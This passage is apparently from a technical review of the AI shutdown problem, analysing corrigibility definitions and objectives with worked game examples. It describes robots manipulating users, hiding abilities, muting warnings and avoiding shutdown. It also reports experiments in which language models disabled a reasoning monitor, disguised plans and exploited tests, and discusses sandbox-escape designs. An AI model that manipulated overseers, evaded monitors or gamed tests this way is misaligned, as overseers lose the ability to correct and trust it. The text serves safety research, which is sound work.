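Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) find in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot with the same goal as a person may also do best to hide what it can do. The two build a tower, and the person doesn't know whether the robot can reach the large blocks. If there is little time or she learns slowly, a capable robot and a limited one should both build the same small tower, because showing her the difference takes longer than it is worth. In experiments with 43 people, short tasks went better with a robot that hid its abilities, and people rated it about as highly as one that revealed them.

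### Two rounds

A two-round game shows how trust earned in the first round can affect the shutdown decision in the second. In round two, the robot proposes to move the wine glass. The payoffs, taken from Chen and colleagues, are 3 for success, −9 for a broken glass, and 0 for stopping the robot. The move succeeds if the robot's gripper is sound and breaks the glass if the gripper is faulty. The human should allow the move if she is at least 75% sure that the gripper is sound. She starts out 70% sure, and the robot starts out 95% sure.

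In round one, the robot moves a practice object that has no value in itself. It can choose a bottle, which any gripper can hold, or a wet glass, which a sound gripper holds 80% of the time and a faulty one 20%. The human sees whether the robot succeeds but not which object it chose. If she trusts the robot, she assumes it was equally likely to choose either object. A success then raises her estimate that the gripper is sound to 78%, and she allows the later move. A failure lowers it to 37%, and she stops the robot.

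| Practice object | What the human does | Payoff by the robot's beliefs | Payoff by the human's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Trusts the robot | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| Wet glass | Trusts the robot | 2.19 | 1.14 |
| Bottle | Allows for the robot's motive | 0 | 0 |
| Wet glass | Sees which object it moved | 2.19 | 1.14 |

With a trusting human, the robot picks the bottle. If it tried the wet glass and failed, it would still be 83% sure of its gripper, so the test could change only the human's mind. If it were less than about 92% sure beforehand, a failure would change its mind too, so it would pick the wet glass.

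If she realizes that the robot would pick the bottle, she learns nothing from a success and stops the robot in round two. Both players would prefer the wet glass, but the robot doesn't benefit from picking it if she can't tell which object it moved. If she can see the object, the robot picks the wet glass, and she allows the round-two move only after a success, when she is 90% sure that the gripper is sound.

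## Requiring that the human stay able to judge

The robot that practised on a bottle obeyed the human throughout, but it left her trusting its gripper because of an uninformative test. An off switch protects her only if she can still tell when to use it. Carey and Everitt made the main attempt to define this requirement. They call a robot shutdown instructable if it obeys requests to shut down, leaves the human vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that stopping it does not leave her below a neutral level.

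### The chatbot

Their running example is a future chatbot whose makers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user may or may not want the conversation to continue. Let l be 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, with equal odds. The robot first decides whether to manipulate her. She then asks it to carry on (h = 1) or to shut down (h = 0), and the robot decides whether it really carries on (s = 1) or shuts down (s = 0). Without manipulation, her request matches what she wants, so h = l. Manipulation reverses it, so h = 1 − l. Her utility is

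u = s·(2l − 1)

which is 1 for a conversation she wants, −1 for one she doesn't want, and 0 if the robot shuts down.

One robot leaves her alone and does as she asks, so it talks only when she wants it to. It earns 1 in half the cases and 0 in the others, for an average of 1/2. Another robot manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so this robot also talks only when she wants it to and averages 1/2.

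No policy does better than 1/2 in this model. A robot that cares only about the human's utility is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and any small advantage from manipulating her would lead it to do so. But if it manipulates her, she loses control of it, and it carries on even if she tells it to stop.

### Obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

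Here S = 0 means that the robot and any systems it has created have shut down. The expression do(H = 0) means that something sets her request to "shut down", whatever she would otherwise have said. If the condition covered only requests she actually makes, a chatbot could meet it without ever having to obey, by charming her so thoroughly that she never asked it to stop. Carey and Everitt call a robot weakly shutdown instructable if it meets only this easier version of obedience, along with vigilance and caution.

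Let x stand for everything the human knows when she makes her request. She is vigilant if

E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x] implies H = 0

The left-hand side is the utility she can expect if the robot keeps following its policy, and the right-hand side is the utility she can expect if it shuts down. She may also ask for shutdown when there is no need to. The robot ensures vigilance if she is vigilant with probability one.

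The chatbot example shows why the definition needs both obedience and vigilance. If the robot manipulates her and then obeys, she says "carry on" when she wants it to stop, and it carries on. The robot is obedient, but she isn't vigilant, and she averages −1/2. If it manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she says, it fails only the obedience condition. She still counts as vigilant under the formula, because she has no need to ask the robot to stop if it will stop anyway.

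Proposition 6 states that a shutdown instructable robot is beneficial, meaning that her expected utility is at least zero. The proof goes through the situations x that she might face. If continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks for shutdown because she is vigilant, and the robot stops because it is obedient, so she gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, she can expect at least that value anyway. Averaging over all the situations gives

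E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution. The proof doesn't mention the robot's goals or beliefs, so a robot that is badly wrong about her values still does her no harm on average if it meets the three conditions. The guarantee for the off-switch game, by contrast, depends on the robot having suitable doubts.

### What vigilance rules out and what it allows

In the running example, the human knows whether the action is good or harmful but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The table adds a new form of influence, a scare that makes her refuse every harmful action and half of the good ones.

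| Influence | She allows a good action | She allows a harmful action | Vigilant? | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | No | 2 |
| Honest briefing | 90% | 10% | No | 2.5 |
| Scare | 50% | 0% | Yes | 1.5 |
| Cure for all mistakes | 100% | 0% | Yes | 3 |

Vigilance requires that the human never allow a harmful action, but it doesn't limit how many good ones she blocks. The honest briefing fails this requirement because she still allows one harmful action in ten. The scare meets it, although it leaves her worse off than if the robot had said nothing. The toddler in the self-driving car would also count as vigilant if she pressed the red switch at every opportunity, even though an obedient car would then never reach the preschool.

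Carey and Everitt accept this asymmetry, acknowledging that a shutdown instructable robot might manipulate someone into being vigilant, as long as its other actions made up for the harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same choice for a different reason. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had asked for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button. The newer paper keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent might do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button, which is a reason to keep some limit on causing shutdown requests.

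A human can also be vigilant while missing important information, because the formula evaluates her request using only the information she has. The robot that runs a machine overnight could mute every warning. Given what she knows, the job is then worth 2.5 on average on the nights when she wants the output, so she is right to allow it. She is vigilant, the robot obeys her, and stopping leaves her at zero, so the robot is shutdown instructable. But she gets 2.0 on average, compared with 2.4 if she heard the warnings, and the robot avoids every shutdown that a warning would have led to.

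Carey and Everitt write that a cautious robot that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception, or withholding information. The muted machine example shows that this claim is too strong, because withholding information violates vigilance only if it leads the human to allow something that is worse than shutdown on average. They note that more information about the robot's plans lets a person stay vigilant with fewer requests for shutdown. This benefits the person, but the definition doesn't require the robot to provide that information.

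### Stopping without a request

Shutdown instructability also requires someone to supervise the robot all the time, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, shutdown alignment, that leaves out her request:

E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1

A shutdown aligned robot stops if stopping would be better given what the human knows, whether or not she asks. Every shutdown instructable robot is also shutdown aligned, and a robot that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial, by nearly the same proof as before. Both chatbots that earn 1/2 are shutdown aligned, including the one that manipulates its user.

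Theorem 10 describes when an aligned robot has to follow her instructions. It assumes that

- the robot doesn't simply shut down every time;
- its decision settles whether shutdown happens;
- it is cautious;
- it is uncertain about her values, so that if she asks for shutdown, or fails to be vigilant, shutdown may be the better option.

The robot is then weakly shutdown instructable, because an aligned robot must stop with probability one whenever stopping is better. If each of the human's requests to stop might be justified, a robot that ignored some of them would sometimes continue when it should have stopped, so it must obey them all.

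A robot that maximises expected payoff weighs harm against gain, which alignment doesn't allow. If it were free to decide, the robot that was 99% sure of its action would go ahead even after a refusal from a human who errs 20% of the time, so its uncertainty doesn't make it obey.

The theorem doesn't cover the manipulative chatbot because the chatbot isn't uncertain about what the user wants. It knows that manipulation makes her ask for the opposite of what she wants, so when she says "stop", it is sure that she wants to talk. The theorem likewise doesn't cover a robot that can learn her values in some other way. MIRI raised this objection about robots that expect to learn later what they need to know.

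The informal argument needs the robot to be in doubt only after the human has asked it to stop. The printed uncertainty condition is much stronger. If there is any chance that she will ask for shutdown, it requires the robot to remain in doubt whatever it observes, even after she tells it to carry on. An aligned robot would then have to shut down every time, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only a human who never asks for shutdown.

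### When the human changes

Alignment and instructability differ most when something about the human changes and the robot's policy stays the same. Alex Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as a reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt's version uses a list of possible changes to the human's utility, each paired with a change in her behavior. The robot is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list, she does at least as well with its policy as she would if it shut down.

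The table shows the chatbot example with two such changes. In one, she learns to see through the manipulation, so her request always matches what she wants. In the other, she stops caring about the conversation and only wants the robot to do as she says, with a payoff of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

| Robot's policy | Original user | She sees through manipulation | She only wants obedience |
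|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, obeys | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Manipulates, obeys | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shuts down at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manipulating her and doing the opposite works as well as any other policy for the original user, but it does worse than shutting down after either change. If she sees through the manipulation, for example, the robot talks only when she wants silence. The obedient robot that leaves her alone does well in every column without having to know which user it has.

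Theorem 14 generalizes this. A robot is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant wherever she was vigilant before it. One direction follows from the proof of Proposition 6, which shows that an obedient robot with a vigilant human never does worse than shutdown on average. That step doesn't require caution.

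For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any robot that falls short and construct a human whom it harms. If the robot would disobey in some situation, they suppose that she asks for shutdown there and that being ignored is terrible for her. If she would sometimes fail to ask when she should, they suppose that the resulting harm is terrible. Any lapse with a positive probability is enough, since they can make the harm as large as they need. For example, if the obedient chatbot ignored one request in a thousand, it would do worse than shutdown for a user who minded being ignored more than 1,000 times as much as she enjoyed a welcome conversation.

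Theorem 14 is therefore strict about rare failures, but it doesn't cover changes that make the human less vigilant. Someone who always enjoys the chatbot counts as vigilant even if she pays no attention, because she never needs to stop it. If she comes to dislike it, she may not notice in time.

### A robot that learns her values

The robot in an assistance game tries to maximise the human's utility while it learns what that utility is. Proposition 18 states that such a robot is shutdown aligned if

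- what it has observed by the time it decides, which can include her request, tells it her values for certain;
- its decision settles whether it shuts down;
- she never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better;
- it knows everything she knows, apart from her values, when she makes her request.

Under these conditions, the robot can work out whether the human would ask for shutdown, and if she would, it also prefers to stop. The off-switch game with a rational human meets these conditions if the action is worth either +5 or −5, because her answer reveals which value is correct. If she errs even 1% of the time, the robot can't be certain of her values, and she sometimes stops a good action.

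Because Proposition 18 requires certainty and Theorem 10 requires doubt, the two can work together only if the human's request resolves the doubt. The conditions of Proposition 18 are sufficient but not necessary for alignment. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says violates the third condition, since she says "stop" when she wants to talk, but it is still aligned.

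Since alignment doesn't guarantee control, Carey and Everitt also give an example in which an assistance-game robot harms the human. It extends the three-way choice discussed earlier, in which one option is shutting down and manipulation shifts the human's report by one place. The example adds another possible human, who differs only in that manipulation shifts her report by two places. Doing what the human wants is worth 1, doing something else is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot manipulates her and doesn't shut down, she also gets a bonus b.

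With a bonus of 0.1, a robot that expects a shift of one place gets these averages:

| Robot's policy | Shift is one place | Shift is two places |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, obeys | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulates, corrects for one place | 0.73 | −0.60 |

The robot manipulates her if it is more than 95% sure that the shift is one place. In general, the threshold is 1 − b/2. If the robot is wrong about the shift, she would be better off if it had shut down. Its only false belief is about how she responds to manipulation, not about what she values. A robot that leaves her alone doesn't need any belief about how she responds to manipulation.

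(Carey and Everitt's printed formula sets b to 1. The robot then manipulates whenever it thinks a one-place shift is more likely than not, but a wrong guess earns 0, the same as shutting down, and not the −2/3 they report. A wrong guess does harm only if b is below 1. She is then no longer vigilant, because when she wants the robot to shut down, her shifted report asks for something else. The chatbot whose user sees through the manipulation is a cleaner example, since she stays vigilant and the harm comes from disobedience.)

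### Vigilance depends on values the robot doesn't know

The robot that cured cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power met Carey and Everitt's definition because its benefits outweighed the harm. They concede that such a robot could also change the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown. They study shutdown first because they think solving this restricted case is probably key to the general problem, and because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

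A more basic problem is that vigilance is defined in terms of U, the human's true utility. To keep her vigilant, a designer or a robot has to know when continuing would be worse for her, which is what her answer was supposed to reveal. Carey and Everitt note that instructability would still help a designer who already knew U if the human's values changed, but they don't consider an algorithm that needs U as an input a satisfactory solution.

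Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to approximate vigilance without knowing U. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human. Designers could remove the robot's incentive to lie, train it to spell out the consequences of its plans, or use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies. They expect some of these methods to fall short because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know.

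Later work on longer interactions has not filled this gap. Carey and Everitt treat a long job as a series of separate shutdown problems, one for each moment, and count everything the robot has done so far as its first action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves guarantees over many rounds but assumes a vigilant human, meaning one who shuts the system down whenever she expects its task to do more harm than good. A designer using those guarantees still has to find a way to keep her vigilant.

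Partial vigilance still has some value. Suppose an obedient and cautious robot leaves her vigilant except with probability ε, and that a lapse never leaves her more than K worse off than shutdown would have. The proof of Proposition 6 then gives

E[U] ≥ −ε·K

In the running example, a method that cut her errors from 20% to 5% would leave a 2% chance that the action was harmful and she allowed it. Since K is 5, the bound guarantees an average of at least −0.1, while the actual average is 2.75. The bound is useful here because the harm is small. If K were a million, the same 2% would guarantee only that her average loss was no more than 20,000.

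## Objectives that give the robot no stake in the answer

Shutdown instructability describes how a robot should behave, but a designer still has to choose what the robot maximises. A robot that maximises the human's payoff has a stake in whether she shuts it down, which is why it may slant a briefing or mute an alarm. Several designs change the objective so that the robot no longer gains by influencing her decision.

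### A payment for being switched off

The oldest of these designs, utility indifference, gives the robot a reward when the human switches it off. Carey and Everitt trace it to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong. Too small a reward would give the robot a reason to prevent shutdown, and too large a reward would give it a reason to cause shutdown, so utility indifference sets the reward so that the robot has neither reason.

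Let H be 1 if the human allows the action and 0 if she asks for shutdown. Let R_N be the robot's reward for its normal task and R_S its reward for shutting down properly. When she asks for shutdown, the robot also receives

f = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0]

Its expected total is then

P(H = 1)·E[R_N | H = 1] + P(H = 0)·(E[R_S | H = 0] + f) = E[R_N | H = 1]

The probability of shutdown cancels out, so the robot gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely. (Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R_N instead of R_S in its last line, which would prevent this cancellation.) The robot accepts shutdown even when it is certain of its goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the key difference from their own model.

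The total is also what the robot would expect if it were sure that nobody would switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits Armstrong with showing that indifference is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ignoring the possibility of shutdown. A robot that plans this way has no reason to keep its switch working or to make sure it can stop the helpers it builds. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference yields a weakly shutdown instructable robot, but only by assuming that every such plan keeps the human vigilant and leaves the robot able to obey.

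The size of the compensating reward also matters. In one naive version, it equals the reward the robot would expect once it has reached the point where the human can stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that this robot may still avoid that point, or turn itself into a system without a shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a more elaborate agent that meets six requirements, including obedience and a ban on building subagents that nobody can stop. The proofs depend on three formal conditions, physical safeguards, and an environment in which one of the agent's penalty terms works as intended.

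The payment has another flaw if the task reward depends on something the human knows. Suppose the robot's reward is U, as in the running example. Without influence, the actions she allows are worth 2/0.56 ≈ 3.57 on average, so the robot expects 3.57 whether she allows the action or not. If it scares her into refusing every harmful action and half of the good ones, the actions she still allows are all worth 5, so the robot expects 5, while her payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. The robot can therefore gain by influencing which actions she allows, even though it has no stake in how often she allows them. This incentive disappears if the reward is a fixed sum for finishing the job.

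### Scoring a plan as if the answer were fixed

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor (2016), replaces the conditional averages with interventions. The robot maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

A causally indifferent robot plans for a world in which something sets the human's answer to "yes" and for one in which something sets it to "no". It gives both worlds full weight whatever it does to her, so it gains nothing by influencing her answer. Let R_S be −k if the robot or one of its helpers keeps running after a "no", and 0 otherwise. A helper that ignores stop commands might add 2 to the task reward. A utility-indifferent robot would build the helper, but a causally indifferent robot would not if k is more than 2, because it also plans for the world in which she says "no".

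Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the method. They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily do it harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, and so is a human's opinion of the robot's plan. Let Z be the delicate part and Z_ā the values it would take if the robot chose a default action ā. The robot scores an action a by

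U(a, Z_ā)

which is the payoff from a if the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default. In the diagram that corresponds to this objective, no path runs from the robot's action to Z, so the robot has no control incentive on Z. It doesn't try to keep Z constant either. It just earns nothing through it.

The table applies these objectives to the running example, with U as the task reward and saying nothing as the default.

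| Influence | Human's payoff | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.57 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest briefing | 2.5 | 4.31 | 1 | 2 |
| Slanted briefing | 2.5 | 3.57 | 1 | 2 |
| Scare | 1.5 | 5.00 | 1 | 2 |
| Pressure until she allows everything | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns are constant, so a robot with either objective has no reason to mislead or inform the human. If an honest briefing lowered its score by 0.01, the robot would stay silent and she would forgo 0.5. A robot in an assistance game would have accepted a penalty of almost 0.5 to give the same briefing. An indifferent robot would also give her the slanted version if that took slightly less work than the log it would otherwise have kept. Carey and Everitt likewise find that causal indifference does not give the robot an incentive to inform the human properly.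 Their proof that it leads to shutdown instructability assumes that the resulting plans keep her vigilant.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still change Z as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a Z to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced by others in different directions, but they have no way to prove this. A human's judgement seems less stable when she depends on one log for everything she knows about a plan, because a robot could ruin her judgement just by tidying up.

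Designers also have to estimate what Z would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these quantities except for effects one step ahead, so the designers need a causal model of how the human forms her opinions.

### Vigilance as a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own proposal leaves the robot with a stake in the answer but limits how it can act on that stake. The robot maximises any reward R, but may choose only policies that are obedient and cautious and keep the human vigilant. If any such policy exists, the best one is shutdown instructable by definition. Unlike an indifferent robot, this one must keep the human vigilant even when that takes effort.

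But the robot will look for the highest-reward policy that the constraints allow. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every night it runs a machine. The machine runs on 48% of nights if the human hears every warning, 60% if she hears only the real ones, and 80% if the robot mutes them all. She still counts as vigilant when every warning is muted, so the constraints allow this policy and the robot chooses it. Her average payoff is then 2 instead of 3. A designer could avoid this by making R closer to her true utility, which the designer already needs to know to apply the constraints.

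### Paying the robot as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and turns it into one that accepts correction. The method first gives the robot a free way to refuse shutdown or any other change to its goal. If refusing is free, the robot has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. The method then scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the robot refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

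reward = Q(action, refuse) + δ if the robot accepts

The robot's immediate reward for an action is Q, the expected total reward under the original goal. The robot maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no later rewards to protect. It receives the reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, so the action can't increase that reward by changing the robot's goal or how its makers calculate the reward.

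Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, the human asks it to shut down half the time. It can also take a detour, which loses 1, to press a button that blocks her requests. With a bonus of 0.1, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10.0 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9.0 |
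| Detour to the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

If the robot kept its original goal, banning refusals would only make it detour to the button. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and stops if asked. Hudson proves that a robot with the transformed goal accepts changes and performs just as well as it would under the original goal until the first request. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the rest of the world responds to the robot's actions, not its goal. An extension covers robots that build other robots, but it requires a list of the actions that would create robots that resist correction.

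Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only written instructions. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% when their instructions described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the instructions made them easier to stop but did not reduce cheating. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to work more reliably, but has not tested this on language models.

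Hudson notes that a transformed goal strictly discourages the robot from preventing a request only if doing so takes effort, and advises designers to make interference take at least a little effort. That is hard to arrange for a briefing, since leaving out a drawback takes less effort than including it.

Hudson suggests that the original goal could give the robot the missing reason to keep the human informed. A goal that rewards only her outcomes would give it little reason, because the score assumes that the robot will refuse to stop, so her answer matters only as evidence. If the robot is 99% sure of its action, even a well-informed refusal from her would not change its mind, so it gains nothing by briefing her.

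### Ranking the task last

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five objectives in order of priority:

1. Deference. The robot scores +1 for proposing its action and waiting, and −1 for acting or switching itself off.
2. Switch access. It loses points for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness. It scores +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
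4. Low impact. It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. The task.

The robot maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ large enough that no gain lower down can make up for a loss higher up. If task payoffs lie between −B and B, the condition for deference is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B·α₅

In the running example, where B is 5, weights of 23, 20, 12, 11 and 1 meet all of Nayebi's conditions if every irreversible step scores −1 for impact. With these weights, waiting instead of acting adds 46 to the robot's score, and it could lose at most 45 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined.

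Theorem 1 states that in one round, the best policy always waits when it can, leaves the switch alone, doesn't lie and minimises its impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the robot, because the robot's reason for waiting doesn't depend on her answer. A robot that is 99% sure of its action will therefore ask, even though asking a human who errs 20% of the time is worth 0.95 less to it than acting, and the self-driving car would defer to the toddler. To show that the human also benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that she is vigilant and that shutdown does her no harm.

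Under the ranking, the robot still has a stake in her answer, though it no longer has one in bypassing her. The task term still depends on whether she allows the action, and it decides among policies that score equally on the other four terms. Many policies tie on truthfulness, since a robot scores +1 whether it says nothing or says only true things in its favour. If both briefings in the running example consist of true sentences, the 99% sure robot expects 4.45 from the honest one and 4.94 from the slanted one. It will choose the slanted one unless the impact term penalises it.

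Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the robot has learned imperfectly. It bounds the chance that the robot ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The bound is proportional to the errors in what the robot has learned and in its planning. The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed a term that grows with γ, the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. If the objective's weights meet the one-round conditions, the margins can do this only if γ is below 1/11, so the robot must give future payoffs very little weight. The bound also contains the sum of 1/γᵗ over the rounds. With ten rounds and γ below 1/11, that sum is more than two billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

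The theorem's other guarantees are also weak. If the robot commits none of these violations, the chance that the human loses more than half of her control within ten rounds is at most 98.8%. The guarantee that she benefits requires an average task payoff of at least B, the maximum possible, in every round, and then allows no error. A designer can rely on the one-round theorem for deference, but the theorem for many rounds gives little assurance about a system that plans ahead.

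### Whether a robot may cause its own shutdown

A robot that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to cause or prevent it. Elliott Thornley wants agents that don't try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, and he proves that this is hard to achieve. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

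David Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, with catastrophes in mind. Less is at stake in the running example, but the ban could still matter there. If the action is only 40% likely to be good, the honest briefing raises the chance of shutdown from 56% to 58%, so a ban on every action that raises this chance would forbid the robot to warn the human. Thornley's wording is about what the agent tries to do, so a robot could still give the briefing for some other reason, but its objective would have to supply that reason.

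A ban on preventing shutdown raises the same difficulty in reverse, because a robot that truthfully marks a warning as false makes the human less likely to stop it. Thorstad limits this ban to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, which allows honest reassurance elsewhere. But the robot has to recognise those circumstances, and an overconfident robot won't. Dropping the ban on causing shutdown would allow warnings, but it would also allow the scare, which deprives the human of half of the good actions. An objective that allowed warnings but not scares would have to distinguish information from manipulation, which indifference was meant to make unnecessary.

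*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the AI system's main goal. The system would work inside a deliberately weak sandbox. If it broke out, it would find an off button, still inside a much stronger outer sandbox. If it couldn't reach the button, it would do its assigned task as the next best thing. Designers would make sure that every dangerous ability offers a way to the button. For example, a system that could persuade people to act for it might only have to get one of them to visit a certain website.

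This design gives the robot the strongest possible stake in shutdown, and Conitzer lists ways it could go wrong. The system might do great damage to make sure it stays off, or people might strengthen the inner sandbox each time it escaped, until the safeguard was useless. People could also come to depend on a system that eventually escapes. Conitzer argues that the design avoids relying on people to judge correctly when to stop an AI system and then stop it. It still relies on them to anticipate which abilities are dangerous.

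Thornley's own proposal gives the robot incomplete preferences. It has no preference between courses of events that differ in length, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter life. Clark notes that such a robot would not need to be uncertain about its goal. Thorstad objects that it would perform badly. In his example, an agent collects coins in a two-step game and can press a button to add three steps. An ordinary agent presses it whenever that yields more coins. Agents trained on Thornley's principle choose between the short and long game at random, however many coins the long one offers. Hudson adds that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

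*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a paper from December 2025, argues that the robot needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences, but here the incomplete preferences are the human's. People sometimes can't rank two options, and may choose differently each time they are made to choose. A robot that assumes a complete ranking will treat this as error. Suppose a human answers half of the robot's questions perfectly and picks at random on the other half because she can't rank the options. A robot that fits a single error rate to all her answers will estimate it at 25%. If it is 80% sure of its next action, with equal gains and losses at stake, it will act without asking her, even though she might never have erred on that question. Letting her say that she can't compare the options would prevent this.

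The same paper gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so no task payoff is large enough to justify evading it. Nayebi's weights do this only for payoffs up to B. Such a priority protects an instruction the human has already given, but does not by itself stop the robot from influencing which instruction she gives.

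## How small departures from the assumptions bring the incentive back

A robot that shares the human's payoff also has no reason to influence her if certain conditions hold. The table lists six of these conditions and, for each, the smallest change that gives the robot a reason to influence her again.

| Condition | Influence it rules out | Smallest departure that brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| The human is rational and knows U | Pressure, scares, simplified accounts | The robot expects her to make any mistake at all |
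| The robot has no private information | Hiding things from a human who plays optimally | One relevant fact that only the robot knows |
| The robot can send unlimited free messages | Filtering what she sees to pass on what it knows | Any cost of reading the messages |
| Both start from the same beliefs | Hiding evidence that would change only her mind | Any difference, if inconclusive evidence can fall between their estimates |
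| She knows the robot's policy | Misleading her by filtering | One filtering rule that she hasn't heard about |
| Answers are free and arrive in time | Acting before she can answer | A cost or delay that outweighs the value of her answer |

Each condition ensures only that the robot gains nothing from an influence. One condition can't replace another. For example, a robot with no private information can still gain by simplifying what a noisy human sees.

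Only the last condition can be relaxed at all without bringing the incentive back. If the robot believes with probability p, where p is at least one half, that its action is good, and the payoff is +5 for a good action and −5 for a bad one, the robot gains 5(1 − p) by letting a rational human decide instead of acting on its own. This gain shrinks as the robot grows more confident, which leaves less room to relax the condition.

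### One expected mistake is enough

In the running example, waiting for a human who errs with probability e is worth 3 − 5e, so the robot can gain up to 5e by preventing all her mistakes. The last column of the table shows this gain when the payoffs are +500 and −500.

| Errors the robot expects | Waiting is worth | Acting at once is worth | Most it can gain by influencing her | Same gain with payoffs of ±500 |
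|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2.995 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 2.950 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 20% | 2.000 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 40% | 1.000 | 1 | 2 | 200 |

The robot keeps deferring until it expects the human to err 40% of the time, but it has a reason to influence her as soon as it expects any errors, even if she never makes one. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that she never errs and thinks there is a 1% chance that she errs 20% of the time. It then expects errors 0.2% of the time, and a free way to prevent them is worth 0.01 to it.

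The size of the gain changes smoothly, however, because it can't exceed the expected loss from her mistakes. If every attempt to influence her lowered the payoff by 0.1, the robot would leave her alone as long as it expected errors less than 2% of the time. This penalty has to be relative to honest behaviour, so if a slanted briefing takes less work than an honest one, the penalty has to make up that difference first.

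Differences in belief also have a gradual effect. When the human and the robot start from slightly different probabilities, they disagree about going ahead only if the evidence leaves one of them just above the threshold for doing so and the other just below it. If the available evidence varies finely in strength, halving a small gap between their starting probabilities roughly halves both the chance of such a disagreement and the loss the robot expects from deferring to her when one occurs. The robot's gain from hiding the evidence that causes these disagreements therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous size.

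The robot's estimate of the human's error rate is also hard to check. In the running example, she refuses 44% of proposals, but a flawless human would refuse just as many if 44% of the proposals were bad. Clark calls treating the human as an informative signal an engineering commitment, because nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour without further assumptions. Designers could remove the robot's reason to correct her by building it to assume that she never errs, but it would then take her every mistake as showing what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could use knowledge of human preferences to choose starting beliefs that favour deferring.

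### Higher stakes

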